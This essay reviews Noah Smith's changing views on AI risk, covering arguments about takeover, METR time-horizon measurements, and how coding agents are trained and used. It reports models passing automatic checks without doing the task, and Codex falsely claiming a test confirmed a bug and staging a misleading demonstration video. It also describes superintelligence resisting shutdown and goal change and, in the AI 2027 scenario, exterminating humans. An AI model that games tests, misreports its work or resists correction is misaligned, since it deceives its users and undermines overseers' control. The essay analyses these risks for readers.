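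The stoner theory is the most original part of Smith's case, and it doesn't require the AI to be kind. But the AI might still be dangerous. Even if it cared only about keeping its score at the maximum, it would still care whether its computer had electricity and whether anyone could reset it. It might want to guard that computer for as long as possible against every conceivable threat, including the people who built it. The theory works better if the AI cares only about the present moment or is too contented to plan.

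Michael Timothy Bennett, an AI researcher who had debated Shapira a few weeks earlier, shares Smith's expectation that a superintelligence would be sociable. According to Play Podcasts, Bennett holds that it would have limited resources and tend toward cooperation. The longest chapter of Smith's own debate, almost seventeen minutes, is called "Instrumental Convergence vs. Peace". *Instrumental convergence* is the main argument against Smith's view.

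### The case for expecting the worst

The opposing case starts from the idea that intelligence does not determine what an agent wants. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. For example, engineers can make a driverless taxi far better at avoiding traffic without giving it any preference about where the passenger should go. Bostrom's own example, which Smith says he spent too long thinking about, is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could understand ethics perfectly well and write a moving essay on why murder is wrong, but it wouldn't care, because knowing that humans value their lives doesn't produce more paperclips.

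The orthogonality thesis implies only that a dangerous superintelligence is possible. Writers such as Bostrom argue that one is likely by adding instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same things along the way. An AI that wants to prove theorems needs computers and electricity, and so does one that wants to make paperclips or cure cancer. Each will fail if somebody switches it off, so each has a reason to prevent that. Each will also resist having its goal changed, because an AI that no longer wants to prove theorems will prove fewer of them. Humans are a problem for all of these AIs because humans use land and energy, can turn machines off, and might build a rival superintelligence.

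MIRI adds that current methods normally produce the wrong goals. Bensinger and colleagues also expect AI to pass the human level quickly, as it did in the board game Go. Within a year, Go programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. If the same happened with general intelligence, humans and AIs might have hardly any time as equals in which to get used to living together.

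None of this requires malice, and it could follow a long period of good behavior. *AI 2027*, a forecast the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has an ending in which a superintelligence waits until people believe it is safe. It cures most diseases and ends poverty, then covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels until the remaining humans become "too much of an impediment", and kills them with biological weapons. In this story, cooperating with humans benefits the superintelligence at first but later stops doing so. Smith's "long-term bet" depends on ruling out that possibility.

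The psychologist Steven Pinker quotes this ending in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), under the heading "Really? Really?" He is as skeptical of AI doom as Smith was in December 2025, but for a nearly opposite reason. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker argued that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and that people who expect a clever machine to seek power are confusing intelligence with the ambitions that evolution gave humans. He separates intelligence from goals much as Bostrom does, while Smith expects greater intelligence to bring more peaceful behavior. Pinker and Smith can't both be right about this, because if intelligence doesn't produce ambition by itself, it presumably doesn't produce kindness either.

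Pinker's argument counts against the view that an AI would love power for its own sake. It has less force against instrumental convergence, which only requires an AI to pursue some large goal single-mindedly and recognize that power would help. It is uncertain whether real AIs will have such goals. An AI that wanted to answer today's questions and then stop, for example, would gain very little from covering the prairies with solar panels.

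### Whether an AI would make itself good

Smith thought even an AI nobody had programmed to be good would become good, or at least non-threatening. Shapira disagreed in their December debate and has kept to that position. In *Living with a 50% P(Doom)*, Shapira discusses why a superintelligence that doesn't already value humanity "won't spare us".

The usual argument on Shapira's side is that most goals seem to be *reflectively stable*, meaning that an agent would keep them after thinking about them and gaining the power to change them. For example, a devoted mother would probably refuse a pill that would make her blissfully happy and indifferent to her children. She knows she would be delighted with the result, but she judges the pill by what she cares about now. Similarly, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips would judge a proposal to become kind by how many paperclips would result, and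 would turn it down.

Some evidence also supports Smith. Humans do not have tidy goals, and reflection sometimes changes what they value. After reflection, some slaveholders freed their slaves, and many people have given up meat. They could do this because they already had conflicting values. A slaveholder who felt some sympathy for other people could come to see that his conduct was inconsistent with it. An AI whose training left it with a similar jumble of half-formed values might also sort them out by reflection, and might become kinder. But it would need some concern for people to start with, so the outcome would depend on how well its makers had instilled that concern.

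An AI could become "non-threatening" without becoming morally better, and this might happen in two ways. The stoner AI gives up on the world because it has found an easier source of satisfaction. Another AI might keep its goals but leave people alone because it would lose more than it gained by fighting them. This kind of peace is familiar from human history, but it lasts only while the stronger side would lose more than it gains by fighting. A superintelligence that could replace every human worker and defeat every human army would no longer have either of the usual reasons to keep the peace.

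### Human peace as evidence about machines

Smith prefers historical evidence to thought experiments. When Shapira objected that superintelligence might not resemble anything in the past, Smith agreed that nobody is an expert in things that have never happened. But he thought it made no sense to throw out everything people know about civilizations, individuals and earlier technologies, and assume we can learn a lot from imaginary paperclip machines. His position is reasonable because both sides are guessing about a kind of mind that nobody has met, and a pattern that has held for many human societies deserves some weight.

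How much weight this pattern deserves depends on why it holds. People who do better on intelligence tests commit fewer violent crimes on average, but they also tend to have better jobs and more to lose by going to prison, and they are as capable of guilt and affection as everyone else. Rich countries rarely fight one another today, partly because they trade and partly because modern war would ruin them. An AI might have none of these reasons to avoid violence. Wealth and education also failed to prevent the Second World War, since several of the countries that fought it were among the richest and best educated in the world. Smith described that war to Shapira as an "industrial technology event" that killed more than sixty million people. He sees such disasters as the growing pains of a new technology, after which things settle down, but if superintelligence follows the same course, humans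 would first have to survive the disasters.

A superintelligence's relationship with humans would also be closer to that of rich and powerful societies with people who cannot resist them than to peace among roughly equal countries. Smith himself supplied the most troubling example when he called the takeover of the world by self-sufficient machines a "very direct analogy" to what European settlers did to Native American civilization. The settlers were richer and had better technology, and for a long time they gained from buying furs from Native Americans and relying on them as allies. This cooperation broke down as more settlers came and wanted the land. They could still have gained from trade, but they decided that they would gain more by taking the land.

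Economists usually leave this option out when they reason about trade. Comparative advantage shows that both sides can benefit from an exchange if each respects the other's property, but not that the stronger side will choose to exchange. In the example of the French tutor, the AI's owner gains by paying $40 for a lesson that would have cost $50 of computing time. If the tutor's house stands on land that could hold $500 worth of solar panels, an AI with no scruples and no fear of the police gains more by knocking the house down.

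Humanity's treatment of animals is mixed evidence. France has roughly twice as much forest as it had in the early nineteenth century, which fits Smith's account. But the trees came back largely because farmers got more food from better land and abandoned the worst fields, so people gave up little by leaving that land to nature. Smith also told Shapira that there are "a lot more horses than there used to be". In the United States, that is true only compared with the low point around 1960. The country had more than twenty million horses in the 1910s and has well under half that number now, many of them alive because people are fond of them. People in rich countries eat more meat than people in poor ones, and farmers worldwide slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year. People have become gentler with the animals they like and the ones whose land they don't need, but not with the animals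 they find most useful.

Smith could reply that a superintelligence would hardly need the Earth. The planet intercepts less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that could build in space might leave it to humans and give up almost no sunlight. Yudkowsky responded to this argument in a 2024 essay, pointing out that a man with $170 billion will not give a stranger $77 merely because it is a similarly tiny part of his fortune. He needs some reason to want the stranger to have it. Yudkowsky is right that the small size of a sacrifice is not a reason to make it. But a very small amount of goodwill might be enough, and billionaires do give some money away. However, the AI would have to build on Earth before it could build anywhere else, and humans would be most in its way during that period.

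Having many superintelligences might help if each hesitated to attack humans for fear of how the others would react. But strong powers can keep the peace among themselves at the expense of a weak one, as Prussia, Russia and Austria did when they divided Poland in the late eighteenth century. Competition might also work against humans, because an AI that left good land to them could lose to one that used it. In *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?*, a live debate in June 2026, Shapira claimed that "the equilibrium is lethal" even if people succeed in aligning the first superintelligences.

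Smith mentioned a better basis for his optimism almost in passing. He wrote that he had always imagined that whatever came after humans would be "in the general human family" and more likely to be on their side than against them. This is somewhat plausible for LLMs, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including writing about kindness and cruelty. An AI that had absorbed human values along with human knowledge would be much less alien than Bostrom's paperclip maker. It would also have the mixed values that reflection might improve.

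Shapira and his allies think this resemblance is superficial. In a February 2026 debate summarized by Play Podcasts, Shapira described future AIs as "goal engines" wrapped in friendly personalities and compared them to nuclear cores in pleasant packaging. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how brain-like AI might behave, argues in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* that people should still expect superintelligence to be ruthless and sociopathic. In other work, he traces human compassion to specific innate drives, which engineers would have to understand and build into a machine. If he is right, an AI would not become compassionate just by reading about compassion, and one trained mainly by rewarding success could lose whatever it had picked up from its reading.

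The disagreement is partly about how companies will train future AIs, and general facts about peaceful humans cannot settle that. Smith's arguments give good reasons to doubt that superintelligence would certainly cause extinction, but they do not support the 0.1 percent chance of extinction he gave Shapira in December. He had conceded that AI would probably get around any physical defense, so to justify an estimate that low, he would have to be nearly certain that a mind he called alien and unknowable would mean people no harm.

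## 13 February 2026: humans will no longer be the most intelligent beings

On 13 February 2026, two months after arguing that a superintelligence would probably leave humans alone, Smith published *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*. The day before, his pet rabbit had accidentally bitten his finger while trying to drag a towel out of the way. The wound needed only ointment and a band-aid. Smith wrote that he would be dead if the rabbit had been a tiger. People mostly keep pets smaller and weaker than themselves, so that they can train the animals and, if necessary, hold them down.

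Humans had never had to apply this rule to intelligence, because nothing on the planet was more intelligent than them. Smith expected that to change within a couple of years and thought it arguably already had. He concluded that humanity's destiny was "(mostly) out of our hands". The free part of the post ends with the image of people sleeping next to a tiger for the rest of their lives.

The comparison is a little odd, since tigers are dangerous because they are strong, and humans can keep them in zoos because humans are smarter. That partly supports Smith, since it suggests that intelligence beats strength and that a smarter AI could control humans. But intelligence alone doesn't put anyone in charge, and the smartest people in a country rarely run it. An AI would also need people to hand over decisions, or some way to take them. Smith expected AI to act for increasingly long periods with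 less human decision-making, and he expected investment in robotics to give it more control of the physical world. Both are guesses about what people will choose to do with AI and how capable it will become.

### "Intelligence is as intelligence does"

Smith accepted that any measure of intelligence can be disputed and that AI does not think as humans do, but he thought this didn't matter. He compared AI to submarines and airplanes, which outrun fish and birds without paddling fins or flapping wings. He wrote that people can value their own way of thinking, but that this doesn't make it more effective.

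This is a good answer to anyone who finds it reassuring that AI "can't think", since a programmer who loses her job to a machine is no better off if the machine has no inner life. But the argument fits less well with what Smith wrote in 2023, when he objected to treating intelligence as a single line with LLMs not very far along it. Calling AI the smartest type of thing on Earth also ranks minds along a single line. He could reply that if AI is better at nearly everything, nobody needs to agree on how to weigh one ability against another. He acknowledged, however, that AI had not reached that point in February 2026, because humans still did some kinds of thinking better, and AI lacked long-term memory and could not learn on the fly. He expected these weaknesses to disappear because he saw no sign of progress slowing down.

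### The evidence he cited

Smith wrote that AI could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solve difficult outstanding problems "all on its own". In July 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six olympiad problems, enough for gold. The medals are solid evidence, but the olympiad is a contest for school students, and its problems already have solutions. There was less evidence on unsolved problems when Smith wrote. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found solutions other people had already published. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 contributed to a new proof for an Erdős problem with little human help, though few mathematicians had worked on that problem. Smith's sentence was a slight exaggeration in February, but AI solved much harder problems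 later that year.

**Software.** Smith repeated a remark that Spotify's co-CEO made to investors, that the company's best developers no longer wrote code. The remark does not show that Spotify needed fewer of these developers. They still had to decide what to build and check what the AI produced. Smith acknowledged that engineers were still checking AI-written code but thought this would soon stop being worthwhile.

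He also wrote that CNBC journalists with no coding experience had vibe-coded a clone of the app Monday, and that the company's stock price "promptly crashed". The first claim is true. According to The Biggish's *CNBC reporters clone Monday.com in under an hour using Claude Code*, two reporters spent $5 to $15 on computing to build a working project-management dashboard that could assign tasks, track their status and connect to a calendar and email. They copied the main features, but not the security, customer support and reliability that companies also pay for.

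The second half is misleading because two journalists did not cause the crash. Software stocks were already falling when CNBC ran its test, and Monday.com's shares dropped 21 percent a few days later, after the company issued a weak forecast, as TBPN Digest's *monday.com stock drops 21% after flagging AI agents as competitive threat* (2026) reports. But Monday.com's managers also named AI agents as a threat to their business, which charges customers per user. The episode therefore supports Smith's view that AI was upsetting the software industry.

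Smith reproduced a Bloomberg chart to show that planned spending on AI "utterly dwarfs" what came before. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft had just told investors to expect roughly $650 billion in combined capital spending in 2026, mostly on data centers. That was well over 50% more than in 2025, but "dwarfs" fits only if one adds up several years of such plans. Smith linked this spending to results by saying that AI's abilities grow with computing power. That had been true for years, but we can't infer much from it about how much more ability each extra dollar buys.

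Smith wrote that AI was "increasingly writing the next version of itself" and that humans might not be involved for much longer. A week earlier, OpenAI had announced that its engineers used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to debug the model's own training and manage its release. This was evidence that AI was helping to build new versions of itself, but not that humans would soon be uninvolved, because the engineers were still in charge.

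### How METR measures a time horizon

Smith's most important evidence was a curve from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. He introduced it by saying that until recently AI had been unable to work on a task for a long time. This could lead readers to the common misunderstanding that a model's *time horizon* is how long it can work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long a human expert needs to do them. AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete.

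Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and had skilled professionals attempt most of them. Identifying which of four files is a shell script takes a person three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules, takes 56 minutes. Rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies to run thirty times faster takes eight hours. An AI then attempts each task about eight times, and a computer marks every attempt as a success or a failure.

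METR fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a human needs, the AI's predicted chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *h* is the time horizon and *β* describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half.

METR puts the horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time is usually four to six times shorter than its 50 percent horizon. If it is five times shorter for GPT-5, *β* is about 0.86. The formula then gives GPT-5 an 80 percent chance of completing a 27-minute task, 68 percent for one as long as the data conversion, and 25 percent for an eight-hour task. These are averages over many tasks. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds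 on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, doubling about every seven months. GPT-5.2, the newest model METR had measured when Smith wrote, had a horizon of 394 minutes, or about six and a half hours, according to the blog *AGI Progress Journal*. A week after his post, METR published an estimate of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which it lowered to about 12 hours in March after correcting a mistake in its calculations. Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but decided by early March that this was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

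### What the curve leaves out

METR's tasks are tidier than most work. A newcomer can do them from written instructions, and a computer can check the answer. Real jobs often depend on knowing the project. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some of METR's own software problems, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The AI's results matched the contractors' times much better than the staff's. An AI with an eight-hour horizon might therefore do what an experienced employee does in roughly 30 to 90 minutes. The models also did worse on messy tasks, such as those where it is hard to tell whether an attempt is working, but improved on these about as fast as on the tidy ones.

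The measurements are least reliable for the longest tasks, which matter most for the best models. When Smith wrote, METR's current task set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the others (METR 2026). The true horizon for Opus 4.6 could plausibly have been anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours. Models can also cheat by passing the automatic check without doing the task. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of the runs that the automatic check had passed.

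Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs far less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes than to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. As a result, the early part of METR's curve makes progress look faster than it was.

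Smith used the curve to show that AI was improving very fast, and these objections do little to weaken that point. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. Consistent errors in those times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than ten percent in every version. The bigger problem for Smith is that his claim was about intelligence in general, while the curve is almost entirely about software.

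### Where the measures stood in late 2026

METR published a new version of the curve on 20 November 2026, with longer tasks and some that require judgment. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the human times were again estimates.

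METR has also tried to measure progress more directly. In its pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), it gave people eight hours to make an AI training program run faster and randomly assigned them to work with either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This method avoids guessing how long a person would take alone, but the study covers only one task.

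AI was still behind humans on work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new AI tests for its researchers, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments. But they were getting better at designing tests. A year earlier, METR had rated every model's attempts clearly below its standard, and it now rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 as borderline. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

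The writer Ramez Naam, who later wrote about biosecurity with Smith, thinks METR's curve gives a badly distorted picture. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used figures from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their own staff give to AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's curve were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Critics suggested to Naam that some of the tasks might be impossible, which may explain part of the gap. If one in ten were impossible, an AI would have to succeed on 89 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. That could not plausibly explain the whole gap, so Naam's figures are a strong reason not to read METR's horizons as a description of ordinary office work.

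The evidence that AI was helping to build its successors had become much stronger since February. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff examined confidential information from the company and concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) quotes METR's guess that AI was responsible for "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration, and calculates that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also said that much of that evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

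Smith was therefore right about the direction and speed of AI progress. Whether AI had become the most intelligent thing on Earth still depended on how much weight one gave to judgment, which is a large part of running a civilization.

### Losing control and dying

Smith's post came out during a week of public alarm about AI. The entrepreneur Matt Shumer had warned in an essay, "Something Big is Happening", that AI could already do much of the work of office professionals, and the essay had spread far beyond the technology industry. Six Foot Turkey's *Peak AI Panic is Back* (2026), a personal blog post, describes how people who had paid little attention to AI suddenly began to share its developers' fear, mainly of losing their jobs. Smith recommended Shumer's essay, though he called it hand-wavy and its author "a bit of a huckster". He thought most people had missed a bigger change than unemployment,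 free software or millions of people on welfare, which was that humans would no longer be the most intelligent beings on the planet.

This claim is about disempowerment, not extinction. Humans could live under AI the way Smith's rabbit lives with him. The rabbit doesn't decide where it lives or when it sees a vet, but Smith looks after it and worries when it is ill.

The two claims need different evidence. If AI becomes better than people at most kinds of work and people keep giving it more decisions to make, they may lose control even if every AI is friendly. Extinction would also require a motive or a terrible accident. Most of Smith's evidence in February is about what AI can do, and none of it shows that AI would want to hurt anyone, so it does not conflict with the case for coexistence he made in December.

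However, disempowerment would make that December argument matter much more. The rabbit is safe because Smith is fond of rabbits. If he stopped caring about it, the rabbit could do nothing. People who had lost control of their civilization would depend just as completely on the AI's goodwill, and if Smith was wrong about that goodwill, they could not correct the mistake.

### The sick rabbit

A few days later, in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, Smith gave readers "the simple answer" to why his tone had changed, which was that he had been in a worse mood. His rabbit was sick and he was grumpy, so he had made humanity's loss of control sound worse than he usually would. (A footnote says that the rabbit has recovered.)

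Smith said he had always expected something posthuman to replace humanity eventually, which might be godlike AI, a hive mind or modified humans. He had grown up on science fiction writers who imagined such things, including Vernor Vinge, Charles Stross and Arthur C. Clarke. It never seemed possible to him that humans were already as intelligent as anything could be, and he thought it would be rather glum if they were.

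Smith also pointed out that the February post had a hopeful ending behind the paywall. In his summary, superintelligence would save humanity from low fertility, "fascist overlords" and the end of scientific discovery by humans. These are all ways humans might fail at running their own civilization, so giving up control would bring some relief as well as loss. But an AI that obeyed its owners could make the overlords stronger. One of Smith's readers feared that once machines could do all the work, authoritarian rulers would see their people only as a cost and might try to reduce the population.

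Smith illustrated the good outcome with the kindly AI rulers of Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. He described life under them as a much nicer version of how the United States treats Native Americans today, and as wistful and somewhat sad but "not particularly terrifying". The comparison is more frightening than he seems to have intended, because settlers first killed many Native Americans and took their land.

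### How much of it was a change of belief

The mood explanation is believable. The free part of the February post contains no new reason to think that AI would harm people, and Smith repeated his argument for coexistence a few days later. He had already compared people wondering about superintelligence to ants wondering about humans in December, so the idea of something far above humanity was not new to him in February. His statement that he had *always* expected posthuman successors is less reliable, because he made it while explaining an apparent contradiction. But it fits with his lifelong reading of science fiction and is consistent with his 2023 post, in which he granted that AGI might eventually exist.

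In 2023 Smith doubted that LLMs were leading to AGI at all. By February 2026 he thought that systems built on LLMs would overtake humans in intelligence within a couple of years, if they had not already. The rabbit's illness does not explain this change. Some of it must have come before December, when he was already taking superintelligence seriously enough to argue about how it would behave. But the news about Spotify and Monday.com was only days old when he wrote, so he may well have come to expect superintelligence even sooner that winter.

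The image of sleeping next to a tiger suggests a fear of being killed as well as a loss of control, so readers could reasonably take the post as a warning about death. In the same reply, Smith told them he had become much more worried about AI killing people than he was three years earlier, and he did not attribute that change to his mood.

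## February 2026: coding agents and what the 2023 post missed

Most of *Updated thoughts on AI risk* explains why Smith had come to worry more about AI killing people. He began with his 2023 post, which he thought was probably right about the LLMs of early 2023 and would still be correct if he had written "chatbots" instead of "LLMs". His mistake, which he called "a big miss", was to assume that an LLM could only talk to people. LLMs can also write computer code, because code "is just a language that can be learned like any other". He thought code was even easier to learn than other languages, since one can check whether a program works.

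The mistake undermined much of the 2023 argument. A model that can write and run programs can write one for each new job, so engineers don't need to train it separately for each job, as Smith had assumed they would. An LLM may play Go badly, for example, but it can install a program that plays well.

One of Smith's two excuses was that Yudkowsky's 2022 story about an AI ordering proteins by email was "not too different" from Smith's own scenario, in which a chatbot teaches terrorists to make weapons. This is not very convincing, because Yudkowsky's AI acts on its own instead of teaching people.

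His other excuse was that vibe coding needed big technical advances that had not happened by early 2023. That is true, but LLMs could already write code. A month before his post, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou et al., 2023) reported an experiment in which programmers with GitHub Copilot, an assistant built on an LLM, wrote a simple web server 55.8 percent faster than those without it. Copilot suggested code, but the programmer still had to put the program together and fix it. Although Smith could have known that LLMs were learning to code, he had little way of knowing how soon they would do it without a programmer.

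### How tests teach a model to program

Smith wrote in a footnote that the most important advance was "verifier-based reinforcement learning that enabled test-time compute scaling". An LLM first learns by predicting the next piece of existing text, which teaches it what programs usually look like. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task and gets a score, and training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A *verifier* is a program that computes the score.

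Suppose the model has to write a function that finds the median of a list, which is the middle number once the numbers are in order, or the average of the middle two if the count is even. Engineers supply two tests, which require the function to return 2 for the list 3, 1, 2 and 2.5 for the list 4, 1, 3, 2. The model writes eight versions. Some don't sort the list, so they return 1 on the first test, and others fail on lists with an even number of items. The two versions that pass both tests get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0.

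A common method compares each reward with the average for the group, which here is 0.25. The advantage *A* of a version is its reward minus this average, so it is +0.75 for the two that passed and −0.25 for the rest. Training then moves the model's internal settings *θ* in the direction

Σ *A*ᵢ ∇ log *p*(*y*ᵢ)

where *p*(*y*ᵢ) is the probability that the model writes version *y*ᵢ, and ∇ gives the change in *θ* that would raise the logarithm of that probability fastest. The two good versions become a little more likely and the six bad ones a little less. Nobody has to show the model how to sort a list, and a computer can repeat the process on huge numbers of tasks. With essays, somebody would have to judge each attempt, and the judges would often disagree.

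*Test-time compute* is the computation a model uses to work on an answer after training. A model can write out its reasoning, find a mistake and start again. Attempts that include this checking pass more tests, so reinforcement learning makes checking more common, and the model then benefits more from extra time. An agent can also run tests as it works. If a single attempt has a 20 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. Real attempts tend to share mistakes, so the gain is smaller, but the agent can still use the test to choose which attempt to keep.

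Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog about LLMs, dates this approach to OpenAI's release of its o1 models in September 2024 in his yearly review of LLMs (Willison, 2025). The release came eighteen months after Smith's post, and this timing supports his second excuse.

Smith's remark that people can verify whether code works needs qualification. A program that returned 2 for the first list and 2.5 for the second, without calculating anything, would pass both tests. Agents sometimes fake the checking too. The programmer danluu, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, describes asking OpenAI's Codex which change to a program had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change and said a test had confirmed it. It also produced a convincing video of the program working before the change and failing afterward,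 but it had recorded the video in an artificial setup designed to show that result. Codex's next answer was correct, and danluu thought it had saved a lot of time anyway, but only someone suspicious enough to repeat the test by hand would have caught the fake.

### What coding agents could do

The agents improved sharply just before Smith changed his mind. According to Willison's *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (2026), coding agents went from making frequent mistakes to being reliable enough for daily use in November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.1. Many programmers tried them over the December holidays and began using them for real work in January. Smith's December post therefore came out before most people had noticed the improvement. By February he was writing about what "we've seen with vibe-coding over the past few months".

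Smith also wrote that vibe coding was already "many times as productive as human coding". Several commenters on Noahpinion doubted this. One software engineer found the agents impressive but had never got them to solve a complex problem without being heavily involved. Another reader had heard from people in the industry that AI-written code needs many rounds of revision before it works for large numbers of users. A third cited METR's randomized trial from July 2025, in which experienced developers took 19 percent longer when they used AI. Someone replied that the trial predated agents. It did predate the agents that Willison found reliable, but Anthropic had launched its agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

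An engineer on the other side of the argument was running about four complex tasks in parallel and had to step in less and less often. The engineer said the limit was a person's ability to keep track of all the agents. Even this enthusiast still planned the work and designed the process that checked it. Smith's "many times" was probably true of small projects in February 2026 but too strong for large, complicated systems.

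The doubts look much weaker now. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) wrote on 24 November that Claude Fable 5.2 could build any software he could imagine and describe clearly. In October he had told the slightly older Opus 5.5 that a strategy game it was making wasn't fun enough. It spent twelve hours testing new features and rebalancing the game, and he found the result deeply entertaining. Willison (2026) also quotes Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown, who said that getting Claude to run on a new family of chips used to take dozens of engineers months, but that this year the company's Mythos model did it for AMD's chips in three days, with "basically no human intervention". Brown was promoting Anthropic's shares to investors and no doubt chose an impressive example, but the work was far larger than a small project.

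### Why robots are not his first worry

Once AI can write and run code, it can affect anything a computer controls. Smith considered three ways this might end in catastrophe, and he feared engineered viruses more than robots or starvation.

In the robot scenario, a superintelligence decides that humans are in its way and exterminates or enslaves them. Smith did not think this was close, because the AI would first have to run the mines, chip factories and robot plants it depends on. He described robotics as "still fairly rudimentary" and expected AI to need humans to act for it in the physical world for years. He also thought AI would need design changes, such as a long memory, before it could survive without people. He still wanted some people and some AIs to work on defenses in the meantime.

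The need for mines and factories is a good reason to expect a delay, because nobody can build them as quickly as an AI can write code. But it would restrain only an AI that wanted to survive and understood what it depended on, not one that caused a disaster by accident. An AI that needs human workers also doesn't have to leave them free. It could pay or threaten them, as conquerors have often done. Smith's argument is therefore a better reason to think that extinction by robots is some way off than to think that people will remain in charge until then.

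Memory may be a weaker obstacle than he thought, because written notes can evidently substitute for part of it. The engineer with the four parallel tasks compared agents to capable new colleagues who "have arrived for their first day" every time a task begins. The engineer therefore wrote very good instructions for newcomers, which the agents read extremely fast. Willison also reports that models became very good at 3D modeling between about August and November 2026, and he considers spatial sense crucial for using them in robots. This may shorten the delay, though AI would still have to get control of the mines and factories.

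### Farm machines and starvation

The starvation scenario was new to Smith's list, and he thought he should have included it in 2023. He wrote that almost every tractor, harvester and food-processing machine in the developed world runs on software, and that AI would soon write all of it. An AI could then send out a harmful update, break into the machines or wipe their software. If that happened, he expected all of humanity to begin starving within a few weeks and civilization to fall soon afterward.

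The timing is exaggerated. The world normally stores enough grain for several months, and many farmers in poor countries work without computerized machines. The damage would also depend on the season, since losing a harvester when the wheat is ripe matters more than losing a tractor in winter. Food processing and delivery are more vulnerable, because cities need them every day. For the whole system to collapse, machines from many manufacturers would have to fail together and stay broken, even though their makers could try to reinstall older software. One reader called the idea of AI having "tentacles" in such software nonsensical. That comment was too dismissive of a prediction about the future, but Smith gave no evidence about how farm-equipment companies write or update their software.

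Smith took the idea from E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", in which people live alone in underground rooms and a vast machine supplies everything they need. The machine eventually wears out, and by then nobody understands it well enough to repair it. This half of Smith's scenario doesn't require a hostile AI either. Smith wrote that if farm software stopped working "for some reason" ten years from now, there might not be enough human programmers left to fix it.

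He saw this as an example of how too much efficiency makes a system fragile. Before Covid, companies had cut their stocks of parts and materials to save money, so they had little to fall back on when the pandemic disrupted deliveries. Programmers who can repair code by hand would be a similar reserve, but the money a company spends on them is wasted in every year when the AI works.

### The trial of coding skill

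Smith's main evidence that people were losing these skills was *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a randomized trial from Anthropic's fellowship program for researchers. Its 52 participants were programmers who had used the language Python at least weekly for more than a year but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. After a short warm-up, they had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio. In one, they wrote a timer that printed a message every second while other parts of the program kept running. In the other, they wrote code to fetch records and handle missing ones.

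Shen and Tamkin randomly gave half of the participants a chat assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and could write complete, correct solutions if asked. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Its 14 questions, worth 27 points, covered the ideas behind Trio, reading code and finding errors.

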